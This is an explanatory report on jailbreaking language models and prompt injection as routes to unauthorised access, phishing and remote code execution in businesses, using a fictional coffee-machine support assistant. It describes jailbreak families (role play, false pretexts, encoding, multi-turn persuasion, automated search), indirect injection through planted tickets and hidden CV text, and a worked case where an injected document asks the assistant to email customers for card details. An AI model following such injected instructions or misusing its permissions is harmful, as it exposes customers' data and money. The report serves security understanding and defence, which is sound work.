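# Jailbreaking language models as a route to unauthorised access, phishing and remote code execution in business systems

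## How language models are connected to business systems

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce or do something its safeguards are meant to prevent. A safeguard can be any measure against misuse, such as training a model to refuse certain requests, screening its inputs and outputs with a second model, or monitoring of accounts by the provider. If a model only answers questions in a chat window, a successful jailbreak yields text, and the damage depends on what someone does with it. But many businesses have connected models to their customer records, mail and internal software, where a model's output can send a message or start a program. A manipulated model can then do harm without a person acting on its output. Companies that have no AI of their own are also at risk, because criminals can use jailbroken models to prepare attacks on them.

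### Instructions and data in one stream

A language model is a program that continues text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then computes the probability of each possible next token given all the tokens so far, written P(next token | all previous tokens). After "Your parcel will arrive on", it might give "Monday" a probability of 0.2 and "purple" almost none. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the end and runs the model again on the longer sequence, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end of the answer. *Generative AI Models* (Alt, Ibisch and colleagues, 2025), a guide from the German Federal Office for Information Security, attributes these probabilities to correlations that a model learns during training, and adds that the resulting text is often hard to distinguish from a person's.

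When it answers, a language model can use only what it learned in training and the text in its context window, which holds everything it reads before answering plus the answer so far. *Context windows*, a guide from Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares the window to working memory. Claude Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens, according to Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?*, which equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages. At that rate, the window holds about 2,500 pages, enough for a policy manual and years of correspondence with a customer.

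The contents of the window come from different people, and developers label the parts. Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2026) describe the usual method in *Understanding and Mitigating Role Spoofing in LLMs*. A set of formatting rules, called the chat template, joins all the messages into a single sequence of tokens and separates them with reserved markers and role names such as user, assistant or tool. Only the software can insert a genuine marker, so a lookalike typed into a message reaches the model as ordinary text.

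The roles are also ranked. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) explains that the business's standing instructions outrank the user's messages, and that the model should treat material fetched from elsewhere as information, not as instructions. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* sets out a similar ranking for instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. But the ranking exists only as a tendency produced by training. The role labels are themselves tokens, which usually shift the probabilities of what comes next in the intended direction, and no separate mechanism enforces the ranking when they don't.

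Databases have a mechanism for separating data from instructions. A web shop's program can send its database a fixed command with a gap in it, and send the customer's search term separately to fill the gap. The database engine then cannot run anything the customer typed as a command. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no equivalent, because a model only predicts the next token and does not inherently distinguish data from instructions. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, NIST (2025), likewise traces many of the security weaknesses in applications built on language models to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions.

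Telephone engineers once faced the same problem. Control signals travelled on the same line as callers' voices, so a person who whistled the right tone could operate the switch. Schneier on Security's *LLMs' Data-Control Path Insecurity* (2024) recounts the fix, a signalling system that sent commands over a separate channel. It required redesigning the switches and became standard in the 1980s.

### A fictional support assistant

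In a business application, the model is one component among several. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) defines an LLM system as the set of software components that put a model to use, including user interfaces, databases and the modules that process inputs and outputs. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian, 2026) describes the typical layout of a web application that contains a model. The model sits between the page the customer sees and the services behind it, and turns requests in everyday language into database queries, calls to other programs, or pieces of a web page. Security engineers call the component that acts on this output a sink. The paper finds that the model rarely creates a new low-level flaw. Problems arise when a sink acts on the model's output without checking it, because an outsider may have shaped that output.

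Consider a fictional company that sells coffee machines online and runs an assistant for customer support. The assistant reads customers' tickets, queries the customer database, sends email and runs maintenance scripts, which are small programs that the support team uses for chores such as putting a stuck order back in the warehouse's queue. It acts through a service account, meaning a login that belongs to a program instead of a person. Its permissions are these:

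| Connected system | What the assistant can do | How far the permission reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket system | Read tickets and attachments, search past tickets and help articles, post replies | All tickets; anyone with an email address can open one |
| Customer database | Look up names, contact details, orders and payment status | All customers, read-only |
| Email | Send messages from the company's support address | Any recipient, inside or outside the company |
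| Maintenance scripts | Start scripts on an internal server and fill in their settings | Every script in the support team's folder, with the rights of the service account |

No employee approves the assistant's individual actions. A more cautious design would narrow several of these permissions, but each has a legitimate reason. The assistant can look up any order and reply to any address because it doesn't know in advance which order a customer will ask about or which address they will write from.

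### One request from ticket to reply

A customer writes that the water tank of her new machine arrived cracked. She gives an order number and asks for a replacement.

Before the model runs, the company's software assembles the context window. The system prompt comes first. It contains instructions the company wrote in advance, such as to answer politely, offer a replacement within 30 days of delivery, and never reveal one customer's data to another. Descriptions of the available tools follow, and then the ticket. The rule about other customers' data is only text in the context window, so it doesn't restrict the service account, which can read every customer's record whether or not the model follows the rule.

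The software also searches the help articles and past tickets for passages that resemble the new ticket, and copies the best matches into the window. Developers call this step retrieval, or retrieval-augmented generation. It supplies facts the model could not have learned in training, such as last month's change to the returns policy. It also brings in text the company didn't write, since past tickets contain whatever earlier customers typed. If a business lets its assistant retrieve web pages, the window may also include text from anyone who can publish one.

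The model first outputs a tool call, a structured request that names one of the available tools and fills in the values, here an order lookup and the order number. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that "The model never runs anything on its own". In the most common arrangement, the business defines the available operations and the format of a request, the model writes a request in that format, and the business's own code carries it out. Anthropic's servers run some tools, such as web search. In this example, the coffee-machine company's software extracts the order number, queries the database and copies the result back into the context window as text.

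The database receives a query from the assistant's service account, which has permission to read all orders. It has no information about the customer who prompted the query, so it cannot check whether the order is hers. The software between the model and the database has to make that check.

The software then runs the model again with the whole conversation: the system prompt, the ticket, the retrieved passages, the first tool call and its result. In this arrangement, the application has to supply the history with every request. The second output may be a call to the script that places a replacement order, and a third may call the mail system to send a confirmation to the address on file. When the model produces an output without a tool call, the loop stops and the software posts that output to the ticket as the reply.

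A model that works towards a goal through repeated tool calls in this way is an agent. It differs from a chatbot mostly in the loop around the model, which matters for security because each result becomes input for every later step. Text retrieved in the first database lookup can still influence an email the agent sends at the end. According to NIST, this feedback can let hostile text redirect an agent towards actions an attacker has specified.

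### The three harms

Unauthorised access means reading, changing or using data or systems without permission. A US government definition, reproduced in IADC's *Unauthorized Access*, covers "any access that violates the stated security policy". Access can be unauthorised even when the login is technically valid. For example, a salesman leaves for a competitor, his old employer forgets to close his account, and a month later he logs in with his own password and copies the customer list.

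Phishing is the use of deceptive messages to make a person click, reveal credentials or pay. For example, a bookkeeper gets an email that appears to come from the company's payroll provider, follows the link to a convincing copy of the login page and types in her password, which goes to the attacker. NIST's glossary definitions centre on tricking people out of sensitive information, but everyday usage also includes messages that ask directly for money. In spear phishing, the attacker tailors the message to one target, for instance by naming the bookkeeper's manager and an invoice she handled last week.

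Remote code execution (RCE) is an attacker's ability to run code of their choice on someone else's machine. An example from ordinary software is Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j, a utility that programs use to record events. The flaw became public in December 2021. *Apache Releases Log4j Version 2.15.0 to Address Critical RCE Vulnerability Under Exploitation* (2021), an alert from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), describes Log4j as widely used in business applications and cloud services. According to CISA's *Mitigating Log4Shell and Other Log4j-Related Vulnerabilities*, an attacker who sent a vulnerable system a specially crafted request could make it execute arbitrary code and take full control of it. The attacker could then steal information or launch ransomware, software that locks up a victim's data until the victim pays.

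One of these harms often leads to another. The bookkeeper's stolen password gives the attacker unauthorised access to payroll data, and an attacker who can run code on a server can usually read any data the server has access to.

### Two routes to a company

A language model can be part of such an attack in two ways. In the first, an outsider uses a jailbroken model of their own choosing against a company. The attacker has an account with a commercial provider or has downloaded an open-weight model, which anyone can run outside the developer's control. The jailbreak gets the model to help with tasks its safeguards would otherwise block, such as writing a phishing message or code that exploits a known flaw. The target company takes no part in that conversation and cannot observe it. The company receives only an email, a login attempt or unusual traffic to a server, and its defences have to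 respond as if a person had done all the work. NIST classes the attacker's dealings with the model as "misuse enablement", which means getting round the restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use.

In the second route, an attacker reaches the company's own model and misuses its permissions. At the coffee-machine company, submitting a ticket may be enough. NIST distinguishes between submitting text to the model directly and altering a document or web page that the model will take in later. Either way, the attacker needs no password for the customer database, because the assistant already has access to it. According to David C's post, the damage could be as bad as the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the connected tools. With the access shown in the table above, that would include reading every customer's record, writing to anyone from the company's genuine support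 address and starting programs on an internal server.

The German guide makes a similar distinction, with separate chapters on the misuse of generative models and on attacks against them. An attacker can combine the two, for example by having a jailbroken model draft the ticket that goes to the support assistant. But different parties are able to prevent them. A provider can train its model to refuse, screen requests and close an abuser's account, while a company attacked with somebody else's model has no control over those measures. The company does have a good deal of control over its own assistant, since it chose the four connected systems and can disconnect any of them.

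## What a jailbreak is and why safeguards fail

A jailbreak, as defined above, requires an input that gets past a safeguard. Other definitions differ slightly. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) defines it as an attempt to get an on-topic answer to a forbidden request by submitting a modified version of the request. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) also counts getting past the rules in a business's system prompt, such as the coffee-machine company's rule about other customers' data.

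### Borderline cases

Some models will help with an attack without a jailbreak because they lack the relevant safeguards. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting to carry out offensive cyber operations or develop exploits, which are programs that take advantage of a software flaw. GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, had partial safeguards. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most requests with an openly malicious purpose, but never refused in ten exploit-development tasks that lacked such framing.

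A false but plausible pretext is harder to classify. Suppose a man tells a model that a company has hired him to test its network, and the model writes attack code it would otherwise refuse to write. If he is lying, this is a jailbreak, because his input got past a safeguard meant to keep such help from attackers. But a genuine tester could type the same words, and the model may be unable to tell the two apart.

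Test designers try to avoid this ambiguity. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a report from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) designed half of their 360 test requests so that the harm lay in the technical content itself. Two specialists rated each of these 180 requests, partly on whether rewording could make it sound innocent without changing its substance.

An attacker can also ask for something harmful in harmless parts. Web developers routinely need a login page or a script that emails a list of customers, and no safeguard is meant to block such requests. Answering them is not a jailbreak, even if the person later uses the page and the script for phishing. A provider could notice the pattern only by looking at the whole series of requests. It is a jailbreak if an attacker splits up a forbidden request to disguise it and the model answers the whole request,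 because the model then produces what the safeguard is meant to prevent.

An attacker can remove an open-weight model's refusals instead of getting past them. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* states that basic techniques do this cheaply, and that whoever runs the model can also switch off any separate monitoring. One of these basic techniques is called abliteration. The altered model answers plain requests, so no jailbreak takes place. CAISI therefore treats its tests of open-weight models, which use only prompts, as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse them.

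### Refusal training and its two failure modes

Developers first train a model to predict the next token in an enormous collection of text. They usually teach it to refuse harmful requests later, when they train it to follow instructions and behave safely. In a common form of safety training, people or another model compare possible answers to a request, and the developer adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of answer more probable. The preferred answer to a harmful request is a refusal, so the trained model is likely to begin its answer with a refusal when a request resembles those in its training.

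This training can suppress a harmful answer without removing the model's ability to give it. UK AISI found that the forbidden information it extracted with jailbreaks was about as accurate as what a similarly capable model without safeguards would provide.

Wei and colleagues proposed two explanations for why safety training fails, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation. Competing objectives arise because developers train one model towards several goals at once. The training formula for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, combined a reward for preferred answers with terms that kept the model close to its earlier version and good at predicting ordinary text. A jailbreak can be written so that refusing would disobey a harmless-looking instruction or be an unlikely continuation of the text. The training then favours both answering and refusing, and the model sometimes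 answers.

To test this explanation, Wei and colleagues took two attacks on GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, and changed only the part thought to create the conflict. Neutralising that part cut one attack's successes from seven of 32 harmful requests to two, and reversing it cut the other's from eight to none. The numbers are small, but the results suggest that the conflict contributed to the attacks' success.

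Mismatched generalisation arises because safety training covers a much narrower range of material than the earlier training. A model may have learned a rare language, a code or an odd document format in the earlier training, although its safety training contained few or no harmful requests in that form. It can then follow such a request instead of refusing. When Wei and colleagues encoded their requests as strings of letters and digits, the older GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly failed to understand them. The more capable GPT-4 was more vulnerable to this attack because it could read the encoding, and it gave forbidden answers to 34% of the requests.

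Wei and colleagues tried 30 methods on the 32 requests. The best method succeeded on 94% of them with GPT-4 and 84% with Anthropic's Claude v1.3. For every request, at least one method worked on each model. Both models are long out of date. The researchers also argued that larger models and more data would not remove either failure mode, a claim that later research has been able to check.

UK AISI compared models' scores on a science test with their resistance to attacks from a public competition. It found almost no relationship, with capability accounting for about a tenth of the variation in resistance (R² = 0.097). The institute attributes differences in resistance mostly to how much effort developers put into their defences. However, Timm and colleagues report that models are generally harder to jailbreak at higher reasoning settings, where they generate more intermediate text before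 answering. They suggest that this gives a model more opportunity to detect a manipulative request and any monitor of the reasoning more to examine.

Li and Fung (2025), in *Security Concerns for Large Language Models*, describe a finding that safe and unsafe versions of a model differ mainly in the probabilities of the first few tokens of a response. This fits the competing objectives explanation, because once an answer has begun, ordinary text prediction makes the model likely to continue it. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) reports support for mismatched generalisation, as attacks succeeded by combining techniques that a model can resist individually. But *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still calls the two explanations a hypothesis and the specific causes insufficiently understood. Wei and colleagues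 acknowledged that they could confirm their account only indirectly because they had no access to the inner workings of the commercial models.

### Families of jailbreaks

In role play, the attacker gives the model a character or a fictional setting in which its usual rules supposedly don't apply. Li and Fung note that such prompts spread more through online communities like Reddit than through research papers. They exploit competing objectives, because the instruction to play the part conflicts with the model's safety rules. Developers can train models to resist these prompts, but the models may then refuse harmless requests too. One popular role-play prompt succeeded on 75% of the requests with GPT-4 and none with Claude v1.3, which had apparently received such training. Claude also refused a harmless request that used the same framing.

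An attacker may use a false pretext, presenting the request as education, research or authorised work. This too exploits competing objectives, because it gives the model a reason to treat a harmful answer as helpful.

Disguised wording, which includes translation, encoding, substitute words and unusual formats, exploits mismatched generalisation. It can also defeat a separate filter if the filter is a weaker model that cannot interpret the disguised text. Wei and colleagues therefore argued that safeguards need to be as sophisticated as the model they protect.

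In gradual multi-turn persuasion, the attacker steers a conversation towards the forbidden subject over many messages. Brodt and colleagues describe this as a way round safeguards designed for single messages. It probably exploits both failure modes, because the attacker asks for only a small, apparently reasonable continuation each time, and the conversation as a whole may resemble little in the safety training.

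Automated search uses a program to generate many variations of an input and keep those that work. Some programs need access to the model's parameters, while others only need to send requests and read the replies. The search can exploit either failure mode, since nobody has to know why an input works. Since 2023, researchers have used it to find meaningless-looking strings that also work on models other than the one they searched on.

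Attackers can combine these methods. Timm and colleagues collected 67 building blocks, largely from public sources, and calculated that these allow more than 100 million valid combinations. Brodt and colleagues observe that any one jailbreak becomes less effective as providers update their models and filters, but the underlying weakness remains.

### What an attack success rate measures

Researchers usually report the strength of a jailbreak as an attack success rate, the share of attempts in a test that achieve the attacker's stated goal. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that jailbreak studies generally count each request as one attempt, regardless of the number of tries. If a program makes 50 tries at one request and one works, many studies record one success out of one.

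The choice of requests also affects the rate. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a set of 160 supposedly harmful requests from an earlier study and found one asking for tips on using adult dating apps. They judged that only one of the ten requests about political activities clearly violated OpenAI's policy. The models in the earlier study had answered between 31% and 52% of the 160 requests without any jailbreak. A high rate on such a set may show only that models answer acceptable questions.

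A judge, which may be a person, a word search or another language model, also has to decide whether each response counts as a success. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, ran eight attacks on three small open-weight models and compared several judges. One attack, which translated requests into less common languages, succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a judge that only looked for stock refusal phrases, but 2.7% of the time according to a language model that scored how specific and convincing the answers were. For one of the three models, 31 of the 50 responses the researchers reviewed only translated the request back into English.

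Even a fairly accurate judge can make two equally safe models look different. Chouldechova and colleagues give the relationship, for one try per request, as:

measured rate = (true rate × share of real successes the judge detects) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it wrongly counts as successes)

Suppose half the attacks on each of two models succeed. On model A, the judge detects 76% of the successes and wrongly counts 16% of the failures as successes. On model B, whose answers are perhaps longer, the figures are 90% and 30%. The judge is right 80% of the time on each model, yet the measured success rates are 46% for A and 60% for B.

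A response can also break the rules but be useless to an attacker. Wei and colleagues counted any on-topic answer as a success, regardless of quality. Timm and colleagues required a response to comply with the request, stay on its subject and contain at least half of a list of harmful details. They used an automated judge to apply these criteria, and human reviewers agreed with it on 89% of 600 examples. The judge wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes and missed 23.6% of the successes, so its results are more likely to understate the problem than to exaggerate it.

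CAISI measured how much relevant detail responses contained separately from whether the model refused. For GLM-5.2, CAISI selected the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks and applied it to 30 malicious cyber requests. The jailbreak tended to reduce the amount of relevant detail in the responses. Few measures also cover whether the information is correct or whether a beginner could use it.

### Why repeated attempts matter

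A language model picks its tokens partly at random, so the same request can produce a refusal one time and an answer the next. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The chance that it fails is 1 − p, and the chance that k independent attempts all fail is (1 − p)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^k

If a safeguard stops 95% of attempts (p = 0.05) and attempts are independent, the probability that at least one of 20 attempts (k = 20) succeeds is 1 − 0.95^20, or about 64%. An attacker who needs only one usable phishing message can ignore the refusals.

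Nguyen and colleagues sent each of 50 harmful requests 100 times to Llama 2-7B, a small open-weight model from 2023, without changing the wording or using any jailbreak technique. With one try per request, none succeeded. After 100 tries, a language-model judge counted at least one success for half of the requests, while the researchers estimated about 42% from an informal reading. Under the definition used here, a repeated request that eventually gets past a safeguard is a jailbreak. Wei and colleagues' definition would exclude it because the wording never changes.

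The number of tries can also make one attack look better than another. Chouldechova and colleagues discuss a study that reported 89% success for its own method and 31% for a rival. The study allowed its own method 392 responses per request and the rival only one. With 392 tries, even a 1% chance per try gives a 98% chance of at least one success.

The formula assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success and that no attempt affects another. In practice, some requests are much harder than others, so an average success rate can mislead. If half the requests have a 10% chance per try and the other half have none, the average is 5%. For 20 tries, the formula then gives a success rate of about 64%, but only about 44% of the requests will have succeeded, and more tries can never raise that figure above 50%.

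Attackers may also improve their chances by changing their approach after each refusal, and a jailbreak that works can often be reused for many other requests. Earlier refusals in the same conversation stay in the context window and can influence later responses. Providers can close the account or block the method, after which further attempts may have almost no chance of success. The formula therefore gives a rough idea of how quickly small risks add up, but it cannot predict how a real attack will go.

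### Recent measurements

UK AISI has studied more than 30 leading models since November 2023. It found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that works across a range of malicious requests, in every system whose safeguards it tested. In some cases, jailbreaks now take much more effort. An expert needed 10 minutes to find and apply a universal jailbreak for biological misuse on one model, and more than seven hours on another released six months later.

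That improvement applies to one of the most heavily defended subjects. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a UK AISI researcher, reports that the same model that took about five hours to jailbreak for biological misuse took about ten minutes for other harmful categories. UK AISI offers two explanations. Some extra monitoring targets only particular kinds of misuse, and subjects with few legitimate uses are easier to block. Much security work is legitimate, so requests about hacking are harder to block without also refusing defenders.

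Differences between developers are at least as large. In CAISI's 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models responded to 94% of malicious prompts under jailbreaking, compared with 8% for US models, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that jailbreaks of a newer model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, succeeded 98–100% of the time in a FAR.AI test, in every domain tested, including cyberattacks. A public jailbreak for the model's predecessor also worked on it unchanged.

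Timm and colleagues applied the same attacks to four commercial models in June and July 2026. They built 1,000 random combinations from their 67 building blocks, and an experienced tester assembled another 500. They tested five domains, cyberattacks and four groups of weapons, and called a combination universal if it succeeded on more than 75% of the requests in at least one domain. The dollar figures are rounded estimates of what an attacker with their tools would spend to find one universal jailbreak by random search. The lower bound for the two strongest models comes from FAR.AI's announcement of the results, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026).

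| Model | Universal among 1,000 random combinations | Universal among 500 expert combinations | Estimated cost to find one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

For cyberattacks alone, the estimate for Grok 4.5 was $24. A new version of a model can also become more resistant to jailbreaks in one domain and not in others. The expert's combinations included ten universal jailbreaks for biological threats on Grok 4.3 and none on Grok 4.5, but in the other four domains Grok 4.5 had at least as many as Grok 4.3.

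The zeros for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible with UK AISI's record of finding a jailbreak in every system. UK AISI's experts can spend hours developing a new attack against one model, whereas Timm and colleagues used fixed prompts. They left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which they expect to work better against the strongest defences but require far more resources. They also tested the models only in chat and scored the text of the replies, so their results do not show how often a model connected to a company's mail or database would carry out a harmful action.

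## Jailbreaking, prompt injection and misused authority

The success rates above come from chat tests, where the harm is limited to the text of a reply. To harm a business through its own assistant, an attacker may have to get instructions into the model's context window (prompt injection), overcome a refusal (jailbreaking), and use the assistant's permissions for something the attacker has no right to do (the confused deputy problem). People often treat these as one problem, which makes it hard to tell which defence would have stopped a given attack.

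### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection means getting an attacker's instructions into the context window. According to Brodt and colleagues, the programmer Simon Willison coined the term in September 2022. In the early examples the injection was direct, meaning that the attacker was the application's user and typed text telling the model to ignore the developer's instructions. This takes no special access, so anyone who can open a ticket at the coffee-machine company can try it.

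In indirect injection, which researchers demonstrated in 2023, the attacker plants instructions in something the application will read later, such as a web page, an email or a shared document. Another person's ordinary request then brings those instructions into the context window. Suppose an attacker opens a ticket about a leaking water tank in March and includes instructions for the assistant. In April a real customer reports a leak, and the retrieval step copies the March ticket into the context window because it looks similar. The customer never sees the March ticket. One planted text can affect every user whose question leads the software to retrieve it, without further work by the attacker.

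David C gives the example of a recruiter who asks a model to score CVs, and an applicant who hides a line in their CV telling the model to approve the application. The line can be in the same colour as the page, or in characters that a model reads but most programs don't display, so a person who looks over the CV first may find nothing wrong with it. Brodt and colleagues add that images and audio can carry instructions.

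The injection is complete once the planted text is in the model's context window, but the attack may still fail. The model may treat the text as information rather than instructions, as it is trained to do, or it may refuse the request as harmful.

### The comparison with SQL injection

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection, an attack on databases that is nearly 30 years old. SQL is the language programs use to send commands to many databases. If a program pastes a visitor's search term straight into a command, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL can change what the command does, and sometimes copy or alter the whole database. In both attacks, text that came in as data works as an instruction.

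David C nevertheless calls the comparison dangerous, because it may lead developers to expect a cure like the one for SQL injection. Programmers can prevent SQL injection with a parameterised query, the fixed command and separate gap described earlier, but David C argues that prompt injection may never have an equivalent. Training a model to favour genuine instructions, or marking some passages as data, can make an attack harder but not impossible.

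OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes guidance on application security, takes a similar view. On 3 August, it released the current edition of its list of the ten main risks for applications built on language models (OWASP, 2026). In that edition, OWASP finds no clean equivalent to a parameterised query, according to a summary by Respan (2026), a company that sells security tests for AI agents. Ariel Fogel, an OWASP contributor, also called the problem unsolved at a security conference this year, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe* (2026).

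Brodt and colleagues object for a different reason. They think the comparison makes prompt injection sound too mild. SQL injection usually affects one database, whereas an injected instruction may reach every tool and account the application can use. The results are also less predictable than a database engine's, so a developer who sees an injection fail once can't assume it will fail again.

The history of SQL injection may still be a useful warning. David C recalls that attacks peaked around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had dealt with the flaw. Safer defaults came only after a decade of breaches. David C expects a similar wave of attacks if businesses build models into most of their software without planning for prompt injection.

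### The confused deputy

The third notion, misused authority, dates from 1988, when Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* described a fault at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the computer can execute, and name a file to receive its debugging output. Engineers had given the compiler permission to write to its own directory so that it could record usage statistics there, but Tymshare kept its billing records in the same directory. A customer who had learned the billing file's name gave it as the destination for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write there, the operating system let it overwrite the records.

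Hardy could not find a faulty line of code. The code that wrote the debugging output had been correct until the engineers gave the compiler its extra permission. Banning the billing file's name would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning the whole directory would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write to it. Hardy traced the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority, the customer who ran it and the engineers who installed it. The compiler could not indicate which one it was using. Hardy preferred to use a "capability", a reference that both identifies a file and carries the permission to write to it. A customer would have to supply a capability for the output file, and so could not send output to the billing records without having a capability for them.

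The coffee-machine company's assistant is in much the same position, since it takes requests from strangers but acts with the permissions of its own service account.

An outsider can misuse such permissions without tricking the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a chatbot with access to every table in a database. When a visitor asks in plain English for the list of users, the chatbot writes a correct query and runs it. The fault is in the application, which never checks whether the visitor is allowed to see the list.

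Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy by adding a check or narrowing its authority. David C argues that a language model is "inherently confusable" because no repair will make it reliably tell whose instructions it should follow. David C therefore recommends limiting what the model can do, and not using one at all if a business can't accept the remaining risk. The post also cites a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista that a model should have no more privileges than the party whose text it is processing. An assistant that has just read a stranger's email could then do only what the stranger could. This is close to Hardy's remedy because the authority comes with the request.

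### The dispute over terms

Specialists disagree about how jailbreaking and prompt injection relate. OWASP's previous edition called jailbreaking a form of prompt injection. In the current edition, as Respan summarises it, prompt injection is any input that changes a model's behaviour in ways the developer did not intend, and jailbreaking is direct injection intended to make the model violate its safety protocols. The practical case for grouping them is that both exploit a model's inability to reliably separate the text it should obey from the text it should not, and a company can cover both under one heading in its security plan.

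Brodt and colleagues treat prompt injection and jailbreaking as successive steps. Injection puts the instructions into the context window, and jailbreaking gets past a restriction that would otherwise stop the model from following them. This distinction explains how an attack can fail even when the injection succeeds. It also separates defences against injection, such as filtering retrieved documents, from defences against jailbreaking, such as better refusal training. The distinction is weaker when the steps coincide, as they often do. When a user types a jailbreak into a chat window, the same message delivers the instructions and gets past the restriction, and Brodt and colleagues concede that the boundary is often ill-defined.

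IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* takes a third position, that jailbreaking and prompt injection are distinct techniques that can help each other. David C defines prompt injection by the developer's mistake of combining trusted instructions with untrusted content and then relying on the answer as if a boundary separated them. Under that definition, a person who jailbreaks a bare chat model isn't exploiting prompt injection, because no developer has combined trusted and untrusted text.

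Much of the disagreement disappears if the terms describe different properties of an attack. Injection concerns how the text reaches the model, and jailbreaking concerns the safeguards it overcomes. An attack can have either property or both, and whether it misuses someone else's authority is a separate question. Three cases at the coffee-machine company show what each definition covers.

Brodt and colleagues acknowledge that prompt injection may suffice without a jailbreak when the model would carry out the request anyway. Suppose a customer opens a ticket asking a support assistant to requeue his order with the warehouse, although the machine arrived last week. The assistant has a script for requeuing stuck orders, and its system prompt doesn't mention delivered ones, so it runs the script and the company ships a second machine. The customer got his instructions into the context window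 and the assistant used a permission he lacks, but this was not a jailbreak, because there was no refusal to overcome. A check in the script for whether the order had already arrived would have prevented the second shipment. Better refusal training probably would not have helped, since the request looks like normal support work.

Suppose a system prompt allows replacements only within 30 days of delivery, and a support worker persuades the assistant to send a friend a replacement machine after 40 days. Brodt and colleagues would call this a jailbreak, because their definition covers restrictions in the system prompt. OWASP's definition, as summarised by Respan, would make it a direct injection but probably not a jailbreak, since a returns deadline is hardly a safety protocol. If a safeguard is any measure meant to stop misuse, the answer depends on the rule's purpose. A deadline meant to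 prevent abuse of the returns policy would count, but a rule about polite greetings wouldn't. The assistant was a confused deputy if only the worker's manager may approve late replacements, because the worker then used the assistant's authority to get something she couldn't approve herself. It wasn't one if she had the authority to approve the replacement.

Suppose an attacker attaches a document to a support ticket, and the software later retrieves it while the assistant is helping another customer. The document tells the assistant to email customers and ask for their card details. A well-trained model would probably refuse, so the document also gives a false pretext. If the assistant complies, the attack combines an indirect injection through the document, a jailbreak through the pretext, and a confused deputy, because the emails go out from the company's genuine address. OWASP's scheme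 doesn't fit this case well, since it treats jailbreaking as a form of direct injection and this text arrived indirectly. The account in steps is a good fit because the attack could have been stopped at either of two steps, by the company keeping the document out of the model's context window or by the model refusing.

### The promptware kill chain

Brodt and colleagues extend their two steps into a sequence of seven, which they call the promptware kill chain. Promptware means prompts that work like malicious software, and a kill chain is a security term for the stages of an attack. They applied the sequence to 36 studies and incidents from February 2023 to January 2026. The counts below come from the entries in their table of cases.

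| Stage | What happens | Cases out of 36 |
|---|---|---|
| Initial access | The attacker's instructions enter the context window | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The input gets past a restriction on what the model will do | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The injected instructions make the model reveal which tools and data are within reach | 1 |
| Persistence | The instructions remain in stored documents or the assistant's long-term memory and return in later sessions | 17 |
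| Command and control | The assistant keeps fetching new instructions from the attacker | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack spreads to other agents, users or programs | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the result, such as stolen data, a payment or running code | 36 |

Attackers can skip or merge stages. In a conventional intrusion, reconnaissance comes before the break-in. In a prompt injection attack, the injected text makes the assistant carry it out afterwards, and an attacker who already knows the target can skip it. Command and control, however, depends on persistence, because the assistant can keep fetching new instructions only if the original ones remain in place.

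The paper gives inconsistent totals for attacks with four or more stages, with at least 21 in the abstract, at least 15 in the introduction and 22 in the table. Thirteen of those in the table reached four stages and nine reached five. Seven of the 22 date from 2024 and 15 from 2025 or January 2026, so the introduction's figure matches only the later period. None of the three cases from 2023 went beyond three stages, and no case in any year went beyond five.

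The paper interprets this as an evolution from simple tricks to multistep campaigns. The numbers show that long attacks on real products are possible. They are weaker evidence of what criminals usually do, because the sample consists of prominent cases, many of them demonstrations by researchers, who have good reason to publish longer chains than before. The four-stage threshold is also lower than it sounds. Every case includes initial access and an action on objective, and nearly every case includes privilege escalation, so most attacks needed only one more stage to reach it.

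### Is jailbreaking the main route?

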